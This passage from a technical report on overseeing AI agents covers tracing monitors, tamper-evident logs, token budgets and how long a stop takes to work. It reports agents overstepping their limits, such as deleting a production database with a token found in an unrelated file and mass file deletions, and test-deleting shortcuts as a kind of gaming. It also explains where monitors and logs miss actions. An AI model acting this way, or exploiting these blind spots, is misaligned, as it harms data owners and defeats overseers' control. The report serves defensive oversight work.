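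Agent-Warden follows the effects by marking the agent's process. Child processes inherit the mark, a marked process passes it to any file it writes, and any process that reads the file receives it. The researchers ran each of two versions of the monitor 30 times on each of two kinds of computer, and recovered the whole chain in all 120 runs. The workload was artificial, and they knew the expected chain beforehand. They concede that the monitor can mark too much, because it links a parent process to whatever its child did, even if the parent never used the result. It misses some kinds of file access, and its marks disappear when the machine restarts. It also doesn't record prompts, so an overseer needs another record to find out why the agent ran the command.

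Killing the agent and all its child processes would leave `file_monitor.sh` running and still able to act on the agent's file. AgentSight would have trouble with this case too, because it follows the agent's process tree. Scheduled jobs raise the same problem, because the operating system's scheduler starts them, possibly hours after the agent's own process has ended.

Bao and colleagues built AgentLoupe to trace such delayed effects. It labels each exchange with the model and passes the label to the processes, files and network connections that result. In one test, an agent created an hourly job that opened a network connection, and AgentLoupe traced the connection back to the exchange that had produced the job. AgentLoupe added 4.5% to 8.0% to completion times, more than AgentSight on two of the three tasks. The researchers tried only two delayed cases and have not measured how often labels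 spread too far or fail to spread.

### Agentverse, a hosted platform without traces

A developer who rents a hosted platform may be unable to record in the operating system, because the platform controls it. Fetch.ai's Agentverse, for example, hosts agents written in Python and keeps a registry of more than 36,000 agents. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) examined the 204 API endpoints listed in Agentverse's documentation in early 2026 and identified 62 missing capabilities, eight of them in observability.

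Agentverse had no traces, no token counts or computing costs per agent, no charts of response times or errors, and no alerts for unexpected behaviour. To find out what an agent was doing, a developer had to request its latest log lines repeatedly and read whatever messages its code had written. A request took about a quarter of a second on average, so a developer could check often. But the platform kept only a rolling window of recent lines, with no search and no permanent record of the agent's actions, so a developer who noticed a problem late might find the relevant lines gone.

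Developers could add logging to their own code, but Agentverse accepted only one file per agent and offered a fixed set of packages, so they could use a standard tracing library only if the platform already included it. All agents in an account also shared the same stored credentials, so an outside service's log of the credentials it received could not by itself identify which agent had called.

Dey and Viradecha rate the missing traces and cost tracking as severe gaps and the missing alerts as a medium one. The alerts may matter more to someone who has to stop a live run, since few people will keep checking a log. The audit covers one platform at one point in time, when the platform's interface was changing quickly.

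### What log integrity proves

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone has altered the log since the run. Append-only storage accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions, so if it works, an agent that can write to the log can't remove earlier entries. It gives less protection against whoever administers the storage. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log under the operator's own control still requires outsiders to trust the operator.

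Hash chaining makes alterations detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, stores with each log entry a hash computed from the previous hash, the entry's number and its content:

*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = H(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *i*, *e*<sub>*i*</sub>)

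If someone changes entry 5, its hash no longer matches, and a new hash for entry 5 would not match entry 6. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that verification caught all 500 tampering attempts in a test, 100 for each of five kinds, including changed, deleted and reordered entries. The hashes in this test also depended on a secret key, so an intruder who could edit the file but lacked the key could not recompute them.

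Someone who controls the log and any key it uses can rewrite the log from a chosen point and compute a new, valid chain. Cutting off the end is easier, because the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) therefore recommends keeping the newest hash and the number of entries with a second party, who can then detect both kinds of change. Large logs can use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one remains, so an outsider can check an entry without reading the whole log. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design that needs 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

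A chained record can still allow customers' data to be deleted. In aiAuthZ, the hashes cover a fingerprint of each message instead of its encrypted text, so an operator can erase the text after the retention period and still verify the chain.

None of this shows that the entries were true or complete when the harness wrote them. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness and made the harness falsify its own record, omitting a model answer in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in 14 others. The chain still verified in all 28 runs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another tamper-evident log for agents, states that completeness is not among its goals.

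Moving the log to a machine the agent cannot reach protects stored entries from the agent, but the log can still contain the same omissions if the harness supplies the entries. To avoid those omissions, the machine has to observe the traffic itself. In the 84 runs with fixed rules, Dai and colleagues blocked every network route except the one through their logging software and denied the harness write access to the ledger. The operator could still have rewritten the ledger, so they also retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched.

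Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses an invented case to show that an intact log may not be complete. A company's agent has a signed, hash-chained log that passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao also proves that no rule can establish from the agent's log alone that every action followed a policy, because an agent that took one more action, a forbidden one, and left it out would produce the same log. One well-documented violation is enough to disprove such a claim.

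### Agents that nobody registered

All of this assumes the operator knows the agent exists. Employees can install agents without telling anyone, and those agents send nothing to the company's telemetry store. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports a claim by the security company CrowdStrike that a large customer searched its computers in August 2026 and found 18,000 active agents, but had approved only 300. CrowdStrike announced the figure while launching the product that did the counting, and the total depends on how that product defines an agent. Even if the true number were much smaller, most of this customer's agents would still be outside its normal oversight.

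Several vendors now sell ways to find such agents. According to Help Net Security's *C1 adds shadow AI discovery to its identity governance platform* (2026), the software firm C1 scans employees' devices for MCP configuration files, unapproved AI assistants and access keys stored as plain text. It also searches cloud accounts for agents without an owner and lists the tools and data they can reach. DQ Channels' *Okta launches Agent Discovery in ISPM to combat shadow AI risks* describes how Okta, which sells login systems, looks for the permissions employees grant when they connect an outside application to a company account. Both are product announcements without detection rates. A scan of company devices won't find an agent on an employee's own laptop, and a list of granted permissions won't include an agent that uses a copied password.

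Finding an agent also doesn't reveal what it has already done. The provider may have copies of its model calls, but if the employee used a personal account, the company may have no right to them. Agents typically inherit the permissions of the people who run them, according to ITPro's *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats?*, so other systems may attribute the agent's actions to the employee. A company can make a record more likely by blocking direct connections to model providers, so that agents on its network can reach those models only through the gateway. This does not affect agents that run elsewhere and reach the company's data over the internet.

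Agents that belong to somebody else are even harder to observe. When OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, Hugging Face had to work from the traces they left in its own systems. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed 17,600 actions from scattered events, using an AI-assisted process that its staff built because they considered the work impractical by hand.

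## Token counts as a signal for oversight

Nobody can read thousands of recorded actions during a run, so an overseer needs a number that changes when something goes wrong. The token count is the easiest to get, because providers normally return it with each response and instrumentation that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions records it by default.

Token counts also roughly measure how much work an agent is doing. The count rises when an agent repeats a step, retries a failed tool call, reads a large file or starts sub-agents, which make their own model calls. Wang and colleagues' survey of agent operations describes agents that keep delegating a task to sub-agents until they reach a recursion limit or run out of time. It also describes agents that get stuck in endless reasoning loops or exhaust their resources by messaging each other. Every call in such a run may succeed, so an alarm triggered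 only by errors would miss the problem.

Khan (2026, *Token Budgets*) searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent software projects and confirmed 63 cases of overspending. The catalogue also lists 47 related entries, such as requests for spending limits that the software lacked. Khan attributes 27 of the 110 entries to retry loops, 13 to growing context and 11 to delegation among agents, though a second rater agreed only moderately with this grouping. Khan chose projects partly because they had reported overspending, so the catalogue can't show how common it is. However, the same few faults appear in software that different teams wrote independently.

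### How input grows during a run

The formula for the size of stored prompts also gives the total input that a model reads, because the harness sends it every one of those prompts. If the first prompt has *p* tokens and each step adds *g*, the prompts of *n* calls together contain *n* times *p*, plus *g* times the sum 0 + 1 + … + (*n* − 1). That sum equals *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so the model reads a total of

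*np* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens. With *p* = 2,000 and *g* = 1,000, as in the storage example, 50 calls read 1,325,000 tokens and 100 calls read 5,150,000. Twice as many calls need almost four times as much input.

An agent that does the same amount of work at every step therefore uses more tokens on each call than on the one before, so a rising curve is not evidence of a fault. An overseer can correct for this by counting only the tokens that are new in each call. In this example, that number stays at 1,000 after the first prompt, and it jumps if the agent reads a huge file. Anthropic's *Task budgets*, which documents a feature that gives a model a token allowance, describes a budget that works this way. In its example, the harness resends the history with each of an agent's three requests, but the budget falls only by what the model generates and by the tool results it has not seen before,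 19,000 tokens in all.

Caching changes the price of the input and the time the provider needs to process it, but not the number of tokens in the context. At best, the 100-call run has 101,000 new input tokens and 5,049,000 cached ones. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price, and ignoring any charge for writing to the cache, this input costs as much as 605,900 tokens at full price, a saving of 88%. The last call still has 101,000 tokens in its context.

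The formula does not hold if the harness compacts the history. Suppose it replaces the history with a summary after every 25 calls, so that the next prompt has 10,000 tokens and later prompts grow from there as before. The first 25 calls take 350,000 input tokens and each later group of 25 takes 550,000, not counting the tokens needed to write the summaries. Total input then grows roughly in proportion to the number of calls.

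| Calls | Total input (tokens) | Cost with caching, in full-price tokens | Total input with compaction (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65,000 | 16,400 | 65,000 |
| 50 | 1,325,000 | 178,400 | 900,000 |
| 100 | 5,150,000 | 605,900 | 2,000,000 |

After compaction, the size of a prompt no longer shows how long the agent has been working. A prompt of 12,000 tokens could belong to the 11th call or the 78th. The overseer needs a running token total for the whole run that compaction doesn't reset. Anthropic warns that if the customer's own software shortens the history, its server doesn't track how much of a task budget the agent has already used. The software has to send the remaining amount, or the agent starts again with a full budget.

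Token counts and spending can also give different signals. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that cached input was the largest part of the cost for an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, because there was so much of it. With a newer model, Kimi K3, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) found that output made up only 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. Smékal notes that the split depends on prices and on how much of the input is cached. An alarm on spending would therefore react much more if this agent began to write at length than if it kept rereading its history, while an alarm on total tokens would react more to the rereading.

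### Repeated runs of one task

To tell whether a token count is abnormal, an overseer has to know how much normal runs vary. Bai and colleagues ran agents based on eight models four times each on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in software projects. On average, the most expensive of the four runs on a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem.

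Smékal used only five problems but repeated the runs more often. Each problem had 12 different descriptions and three settings for how much the model should reason, and the agent worked on every combination 15 times, for a total of 2,700 runs. Costs for the same combination typically varied by a factor of 1.34. If they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of runs cost between 1/1.34 and 1.34 times the typical amount. The most expensive of four such runs would usually cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, which fits the average Bai and colleagues found. This variation does not explain the factor of 30, and an overseer should expect a few runs far outside the usual range.

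Some of this variation remains even if the operator turns the model's randomness down to zero. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) notes that models served over a network can still answer the same prompt differently. One different tool call can then change the rest of the run and its token count. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts consistent costs across repeated runs as part of an agent's reliability, along with consistent outcomes and similar steps.

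High token use is a poor guide to whether a run will succeed. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each problem by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files, though not every expensive run was repetitive. An overseer can look for this repetition in a trace's tool calls, which is a more specific signal than a large token total. *BrainBench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing recordings of brain activity, also found that configurations with higher token use did not necessarily rank higher, so the pattern is not limited to programming.

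Agents also tend to keep going when they are failing. Bai and colleagues compared 230 problems that all eight models solved with 100 that none of them solved. Most models used more tokens on the unsolved problems. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi K2. The researchers suggest that the models had no reliable way to recognise a hopeless task and stop. An external token limit can save money, but it would have to vary by model, because the same excess could be normal for one and alarming for another.

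### Forecasts and fixed thresholds

A forecast of token use for each task would give the overseer a better limit than one number for all tasks. Human estimates of difficulty help only a little with this forecast. In the study by Bai and colleagues, 6.7% of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

The agents' own forecasts were not much better. Bai and colleagues let each agent inspect the problem and estimate its token use before starting work. The correlation between forecast and actual use never exceeded 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, and every model tended to underestimate. A limit based on these forecasts would interrupt many ordinary runs. Forecasting also used more than twice as many tokens as the task itself for two of the models, though it added less than 6% for GPT-5.2.

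Smékal forecast costs more accurately by measuring trial runs. A forecast for a new problem that used only data from the other problems had a typical error of 161%. One trial run, which cost 11 cents, reduced the error to 36%, and ten reduced it to 25%. After one trial, the operator would need to multiply the forecast by 1.9 to cover the average cost in 90% of the combinations. An individual run could still exceed that amount because repeated runs differ. The method suits a company whose agents do similar jobs every day, but it is less useful for a task an agent will do only once.

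A fixed threshold doesn't account for most of what determines normal use. In Smékal's experiment, the typical cost of a run rose from 11.7 cents at the lowest reasoning setting to 56.1 cents at the highest. Cutting a full task description to a short statement of what the user wanted raised costs by 29.7% on average, and by 115% for one problem. If a company sets its threshold for the cheapest configuration, it will interrupt ordinary work whenever someone changes a setting or writes a shorter request. A threshold set for the most expensive configuration lets a cheap agent loop for a long time before triggering an alert.

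The refund agent has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its run uses a total of 9,050 input and output tokens. Suppose the operator sets an alarm at twice that amount, and a customer asks about more than one order. If each extra lookup adds 600 tokens to the next prompt and each extra answer has 100 tokens, the total passes the threshold on the second additional model call, even though the agent has done nothing wrong. But an agent that sends every customer a refund they didn't ask for could stay below the threshold in every run.

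Operators can reduce these errors by comparing a run with earlier runs of the same agent version, model and kind of task. Anthropic recommends measuring token use on a representative sample of tasks, then starting with a budget at the 99th percentile. About one ordinary run in a hundred would still exceed that budget, so exceeding it is a reason to inspect the run but doesn't prove a fault.

### Budgets and half-finished work

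Operators can limit token use by setting budgets for a single model call, a run, a user or a period such as a day. Different parts of the system can enforce these budgets.

| Budget for | Who can enforce it | What happens when it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| One model call | Model provider | The answer breaks off |
| One run | Harness, or the provider if it hosts the agent | The agent gets no further model calls, and the run pauses or ends |
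| One user | Gateway or a shared quota service | Further calls for that user fail |
| One day | Gateway, quota service or provider | Calls fail for every run that shares the budget |

A token budget for each run best suits an overseer who wants to stop one agent and leave the rest alone. A limit on each call does not stop a loop, because the agent can make another call. A shared daily limit does stop it, but one faulty agent may use up the allowance of all the others.

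Anthropic offers an advisory budget and an enforced one. With the advisory task budget, the model sees a running count of its remaining tokens and is supposed to finish before they run out, but it may exceed the limit if stopping in the middle of an action would be more disruptive. Anthropic's servers enforce the other budget, which applies to agents that Anthropic hosts. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates it on a market research agent with a limit of 10 cents. The server checks the total between model requests, so the request that crosses the limit still finishes, and the agent had spent 12 cents when it paused. Its files and conversation remained intact. After Avilla raised the limit to $5, the agent continued from the same point and finished at $1.83. The limit also covers the agent's sub-agents. An operator can add it only when creating the session.

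Where the software keeps the count also matters. Docker's software for running agents has its own budgets, but it keeps the counters in memory, so they reset to zero after a restart, even if the agent resumes an old conversation. An agent that repeatedly crashes and restarts could therefore far exceed its budget.

Parallel sub-agents can overspend a shared budget even without a restart. If $1 remains and three sub-agents each plan a 60-cent call, all three may check the balance before any has paid. In Khan's tests, an unprotected counter exceeded its limit in all 30 trials, but it never did when only one sub-agent at a time could check and update it. The software can also reserve the expected cost before each call, though the estimate has to be high to be safe. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost, so it could refuse work that the budget would have covered.

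An agent may run out of budget partway through a task. Suppose the refund agent has a limit of 5,000 tokens. Its first two model calls use 5,350, and the second ends with requests to send the email and issue the refund. If the harness checks the budget only before model calls, it will execute both tools and then refuse the third model call, in which the agent would have reported to the user. If it also checks before tool calls, it will execute neither. In a longer run, the agent could reach the limit between two such actions, with only the first done. Pausing the agent preserves its state, so a person can let it finish, but customers and other systems may act on the half-finished work in the meantime.

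### Amazon's five-month overrun

A company can have the figures it needs to spot a problem and still miss it. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report on internal discussions at Amazon. A project used Anthropic's Claude to match authors with product listings. It cost $1.8 million, ran 860% over budget and failed, and nobody noticed the overspending for five months. These numbers imply an original budget of about $190,000 and average spending of roughly $12,000 a day.

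The published accounts don't establish that an agent was looping, and this may have been a badly configured series of separate model calls. The case is still relevant because ordinary faulty software often crashes, whereas this job kept running and adding to the bill. In *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*, Jacobs describes another project whose $134,000 overspend went unnoticed for more than two weeks. Amazon replied that these were small, isolated examples. According to both accounts, its engineers are now working on automatic limits.

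Smaller overruns can happen much faster. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent belonging to the chief executive of Maxio, a software company, ran up a bill of about $1,000 in one weekend. An operator who relied on a monthly invoice would learn of either problem too late to stop it, so operators need the token count during the run.

### Whether the count is correct

The token count in a trace is usually the one the provider reported. A customer can recount the prompt and the visible answer if the provider publishes its tokenizer. But many models also generate reasoning before they answer, and customers often can't recount those tokens because the provider shows only a summary of the reasoning or nothing. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) notes that OpenAI and Google charge for these hidden tokens, and gives an example of a call with 2,624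 of them.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls the resulting risk "token inflation". In the simplest case, a provider reports more tokens than the model generated. The paper also warns that providers could inflate the number of calls, and it proposes audits that would work without access to the full reasoning. Researchers have since designed several such audits. *Predictive Auditing* uses the question and answer to estimate how long the hidden reasoning should have been, then checks whether the reported count is plausible. *CoIn* (2025) relies on an outside auditor, who checks the count against a hash tree of the hidden tokens and tests whether the reasoning is relevant to the answer. It detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts in its designers' experiments.

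These audits are less reliable against a provider that tries to defeat them. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three audits, including these two, and found that a dishonest provider could overstate its counts and still pass, because every audit depended on evidence the provider controlled. The paper recommends using evidence the provider doesn't control, such as secure hardware that certifies the computation, cryptographic proofs, or a third party that repeats the computation. The experiments show that a provider could overstate its counts this way, but not that any provider does.

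Overstated token counts matter less for oversight than for billing. If a provider overstated every count by 20%, a looping agent would still stand out from its earlier runs. Inconsistent or missing counts are a bigger problem. Khan warns that when a customer cancels an answer while the model is still generating it, the provider may never send the final count. An overseer who stops a run this way may then lack the count for the call that caused concern. Khan also reports that hidden reasoning can exceed the output limit a customer sets for some models, including Anthropic's. Anthropic, however, describes its limit as a hard cap on everything the model generates in one request. Operators who depend on such a limit should test it with the model they use.

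The operator can count model calls and tool calls without relying on the provider. If the reported tokens double while the number of calls and the length of the visible text stay the same, the model may be reasoning for longer, or the provider may have changed how it counts. The operator can't tell which from the totals, but knows that the increase didn't come from the agent taking more steps.

### Harm that takes few tokens

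Even an accurate count measures only the amount of text, and harmful actions are often short. A command that deletes a directory may take 20 tokens. In the 100-call run above, that is about 0.0004% of the input, while repeated runs of the same task commonly differ by a third, so no threshold on the total could pick out the command. Changing a refund from $50 to $5,000 might add no more than a token or two.

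A harmful shortcut can lower an agent's token count. A programming agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug may finish after a few calls, well within its budget and with fewer tokens than an agent that fixes the bug.

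## Latency, run duration and the time left to intervene

A harmful command may use few tokens, but it still takes time, and an overseer can stop it only before it finishes. Latency is the time between the start of an operation and its result. In an agent run, it consists of the time spent waiting for the model's first token, generating the rest of the answer, executing tools, queueing, and waiting for people.

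A model call may wait in a queue at the provider before the model processes the prompt and generates the first token. The time to first token therefore grows when the provider is busy or when the prompt contains a lot of uncached text. The model generates the rest of the answer token by token, so the remaining time depends mainly on the answer's length. Tool calls can queue too, for example if a payment service handles requests one at a time.

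Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the reference for Claude Code's telemetry, lists fields that separate some of these parts. A model call's span includes the time to first token, the number of attempts, and a total duration that also covers failed attempts. A tool call has one child span for the wait for permission and another for the execution. For the refund, these would show a 240-second wait and a 1.2-second execution, which OpenTelemetry's conventions combine in one tool span. Neither measures the provider's queue separately, so a customer sees time in the queue only as part of the time to first token.

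### The critical path of the refund run

The critical path is the chain of steps that determines how long the whole run takes. In the refund run, it consists of the approval wait, the three model calls, the order lookup and the refund:

240 + (2 + 3 + 1) + (0.5 + 1.2) = 247.7 seconds

The agent sends the email, which takes 0.8 seconds, during the approval wait, so it is off the critical path. It could take 240 seconds longer without delaying the end of the run. A model twice as fast would save 3 seconds, or 1.2% of the total, while a reviewer who answered after one minute would save 3 minutes.

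An engineer who wants to speed up the agent can ignore the email, but an overseer can't, because nobody can undo it.

### Percentiles and averages

Studies differ on where agents spend most of their time. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that model calls took 71% to 98% of the run time across its benchmarks. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) measured ten applications, with runs lasting from seconds to several hours, and found that components other than the model, such as tools and databases, took most of the time. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), the model took 40% to 45% of the time and tools took 13% to 24%, while starting the agent and its container took most of the rest. The split depends on the task, so durations, like token counts, need a separate baseline for each kind of agent.

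Averages make poor baselines because a few slow calls can dominate them. According to *TraceLab* (2026), tool calls by programming agents took 16.8 seconds on average. For agents running on Claude, 70% of calls took less than a second, but the 4.9% that took over a minute made up 92% of all tool time.

The average duration of tool calls can't distinguish a few very slow calls from a general slowdown. If 95 calls take 1 second each and five take 300, the average is about 16 seconds. It would be the same if every call took 16 seconds, which might mean that the whole service had slowed down. The median and the 95th or 99th percentile together would tell the two situations apart. The 95th percentile is the duration that 95% of calls do not exceed. *SPORK* (2026) measured tool calls on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research tasks, and found a median of 1.19 seconds and a 95th percentile of 70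 seconds.

Overseers also have to consider how many calls each run makes. If 5% of calls exceed a limit, and calls are independent, the chance that a run of *n* calls has at least one above the limit is

1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>

which is 64% for 20 calls. An alarm at the 95th percentile of single calls would therefore go off in most runs of that length. An operator can set a higher limit for single calls, or compare the duration of the whole run with earlier runs of the same kind.

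### What unusual timing may indicate

OpenTelemetry gives the example of an agent that takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question. The model or a tool may have been slow, or the agent may have been retrying. The total time isn't enough to identify the cause, and the duration of each step often isn't either.

| Possible cause | What the overseer sees | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
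| Stuck tool | A tool call that does not end | The tool server's own log |
| Retries | A long model call with an answer of ordinary length | The number of attempts and their errors |
| Overloaded provider | A long wait for the first token | Overload errors, or the same delay in other runs |
| Unexpected work | More calls than usual, or longer ones | Tool names, arguments and output token counts |

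*AgentLens* (2026) tries to separate wasted time from useful work. Its "retry spiral" measure includes the time of tool calls that return a failure code and some of the time before failed model calls. This helps find an agent that keeps repeating a broken command. But the measure also counts a failed test as wasted time when a programming agent goes on to fix the bug and rerun the test, so the overseer still has to look at what the agent changed between attempts.

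A run can also be suspiciously fast. If the refund tool finishes in 1.2 seconds instead of 241.2, either a reviewer approved the payment at once or the harness skipped the approval. Claude Code's trace helps distinguish the two cases because it records where each permission decision came from.

### Heartbeats

Standard tracing exports a span only after it ends, so a tool call that has been working for 20 minutes can look the same as a process that crashed 20 minutes ago. A process can show the overseer that it is still running by sending a heartbeat, which is a short message sent at regular intervals.

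The overseer has to decide how many missed heartbeats to tolerate. Suppose an agent sends one every 10 seconds and the network loses 1% of them at random. An alarm after one missed heartbeat would go off falsely about every 17 minutes. An alarm after three in a row would go off falsely about once in four months, but it would take about 30 seconds to detect a real crash. Network failures often drop more than one message in a row, so false alarms after three misses would be more common than this.

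Heartbeats may continue while the agent loop is stuck if a separate part of the program sends them, so each one should include the number of completed steps, the current operation and its start time. An overseer who receives heartbeats but sees no new steps can then check whether the agent is waiting for a person, a tool or the model. If the heartbeats stop, the process may have died or lost its connection, but a tool server may still be carrying out the agent's last request.

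*AI Agent Autonomy*, a study by Jellyfish Research, whose company sells software for measuring engineering work, uses heartbeats from Claude Code to distinguish active minutes from total minutes. In a small sample of the longest runs, one agent had spent over three hours waiting for an automated build and test process. Another woke up every ten minutes to check something and produced no output. An alarm based only on total duration would treat both like an agent that had worked continuously for hours.

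### How long agents work unattended

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. For Claude Code, it measured turns, which start when the agent begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user.

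The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic doubts that better models alone caused the rise, because it was smooth across model releases, and suggests that users had come to trust the agent more and were giving it more ambitious tasks.

Experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions individually but interrupted the agent more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context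 or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was "slow, hanging, or excessive". Users who interrupt a slow agent may not know why it is slow.

These figures come from one provider and mostly cover programming, where people can test the results. Claude itself classified the reasons for interruptions. Anthropic couldn't link its other customers' separate model requests into complete runs, so its figures on unattended duration come only from Claude Code.

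Jellyfish's data, which extend to late April 2026, show a median turn length of 1 minute, a 95th percentile of 8 minutes, a 99th of 27 minutes and a 99.9th of 94 minutes. The median is consistent with Anthropic's 45 seconds, because Jellyfish adds one minute to the time between the first and last recorded minute and so can't report less than 1 minute. The data don't establish that the longest runs have doubled in length since January, because Jellyfish studied different users, defined a turn differently and included idle time. It classed 83% of the longest turns as having low supervision, meaning a person was active for at most 30% of the time. It couldn't tell whether a person who stepped in was interrupting the agent or giving it more information.

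### Exposure before a stop takes effect

If an agent makes *r* tool calls per second and a stop takes *D* seconds to work, the agent makes about *r* times *D* further calls in the meantime. The delay has four parts: exporting the record, detecting the problem, deciding what to do, and stopping the run. The number of further calls is therefore

*N* = *r*(*d*<sub>export</sub> + *d*<sub>detection</sub> + *d*<sub>decision</sub> + *d*<sub>stopping</sub>)

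Suppose an agent makes one tool call every 5 seconds, so *r* is 0.2 calls per second. If the four delays are 5, 60, 300 and 10 seconds, the agent makes 0.2 × 375 = 75 calls after the first harmful one.

A 5-second export delay is realistic. According to Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry*, Claude Code exports traces and logs every 5 seconds by default, and metrics every 60 seconds. Operators can shorten these intervals, but most of the delay is the time the person takes to decide.

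| Arrangement | Total delay (s) | Further calls |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 375 | 75 |
| Traces exported every second | 371 | 74 |
| Detection from metrics exported every 60 seconds | 430 | 86 |
| Automatic stop without a human decision | 75 | 15 |
| Ten sub-agents, each working at the same rate | 375 | 750 |

An automatic stop reduces the exposure by 80%, but false alarms then interrupt ordinary work without anyone checking first. Killing the process can also destroy evidence. Anthropic warns that unexported telemetry is lost if Claude Code is killed before it can shut down properly, so the record of the last few seconds may be missing.

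The formula assumes a steady rate, but *AgentLens* found that agents alternate between waiting for the model and bursts of tool activity. The actual number of calls depends on when the problem begins and can't exceed the number left in the run. The median Claude Code turn lasts 45 seconds, so many runs will end long before the 375 seconds have passed. The delay also increases if the harmful tool call takes a long time, because the harness exports the call's span only after it finishes.

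Most of the 75 calls will usually be harmless. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of almost a million tool calls from its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, although it couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones. At that rate, 75 calls would include 0.6 irreversible ones on average. But the share must vary widely between agents. An agent that deletes old customer accounts might make 75 irreversible calls in a row.

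### PocketOS and other fast deletions

The formula counts further calls, but the first call can do all the damage. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes such a case from 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. A programming agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume contained the live customer database and its backups.

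Crane puts the duration at nine seconds. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* also attributes the figure to him, and Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, does not confirm it. Railway's account does confirm that the agent found the token on the user's machine and sent a valid deletion request, which Railway's API executed immediately without offering a way to undo it. Railway's dashboard would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours.

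A Railway employee had already explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions through the dashboard. The employee was responding after another customer lost a volume on 13 April.

Crane first restored a three-month-old backup of the PocketOS data, and more than 30 hours after the deletion he still didn't know whether Railway could recover anything newer. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports. Customers had meanwhile spent a Saturday without their recent bookings, so the deletion did harm even though it proved reversible.

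With the delays in the example, a stop would have taken effect about six minutes after the deletion finished. Faster detection would hardly have helped. If the deletion request took nine seconds, as Crane describes it, standard tracing would have exported the request's span only after the database was gone. The span of the preceding model call might have contained the command, but a 5-second export delay would have left only four seconds to detect the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent.

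In a more recent case, a faster stop could have saved part of the data. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* calls the deletion alleged, so the figures are best treated as illustrative. If the agent deleted files at a steady rate, about 466 per second, an automatic stop after 75 seconds would have saved about 13,000 files, and one after 15 seconds about 41,000. A person who needed five minutes to decide would have saved none. If a single shell command deleted all the files, only a monitor that could observe the deletion in progress, such as one in the operating system, would have detected it in time.

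### Which harms to interrupt and which to block

A person can interrupt harm that builds up for longer than the total delay, such as when an agent overspends for hours, works on the wrong task, or gradually copies a large database to the wrong place. Some damage will occur before the agent stops, but the overseer can prevent the rest. Quick, irreversible actions, such as revealing a password or deleting the only copy of a file, have to be blocked beforehand.

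Approval gates can block irreversible actions, but if every action needs approval, people may click through requests without reading them. Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that people need to be able to intervene when it matters. If an irreversible action takes only a few seconds, they can do so only before it starts. If Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible is roughly right, a gate for those calls alone would interrupt about one in 125.

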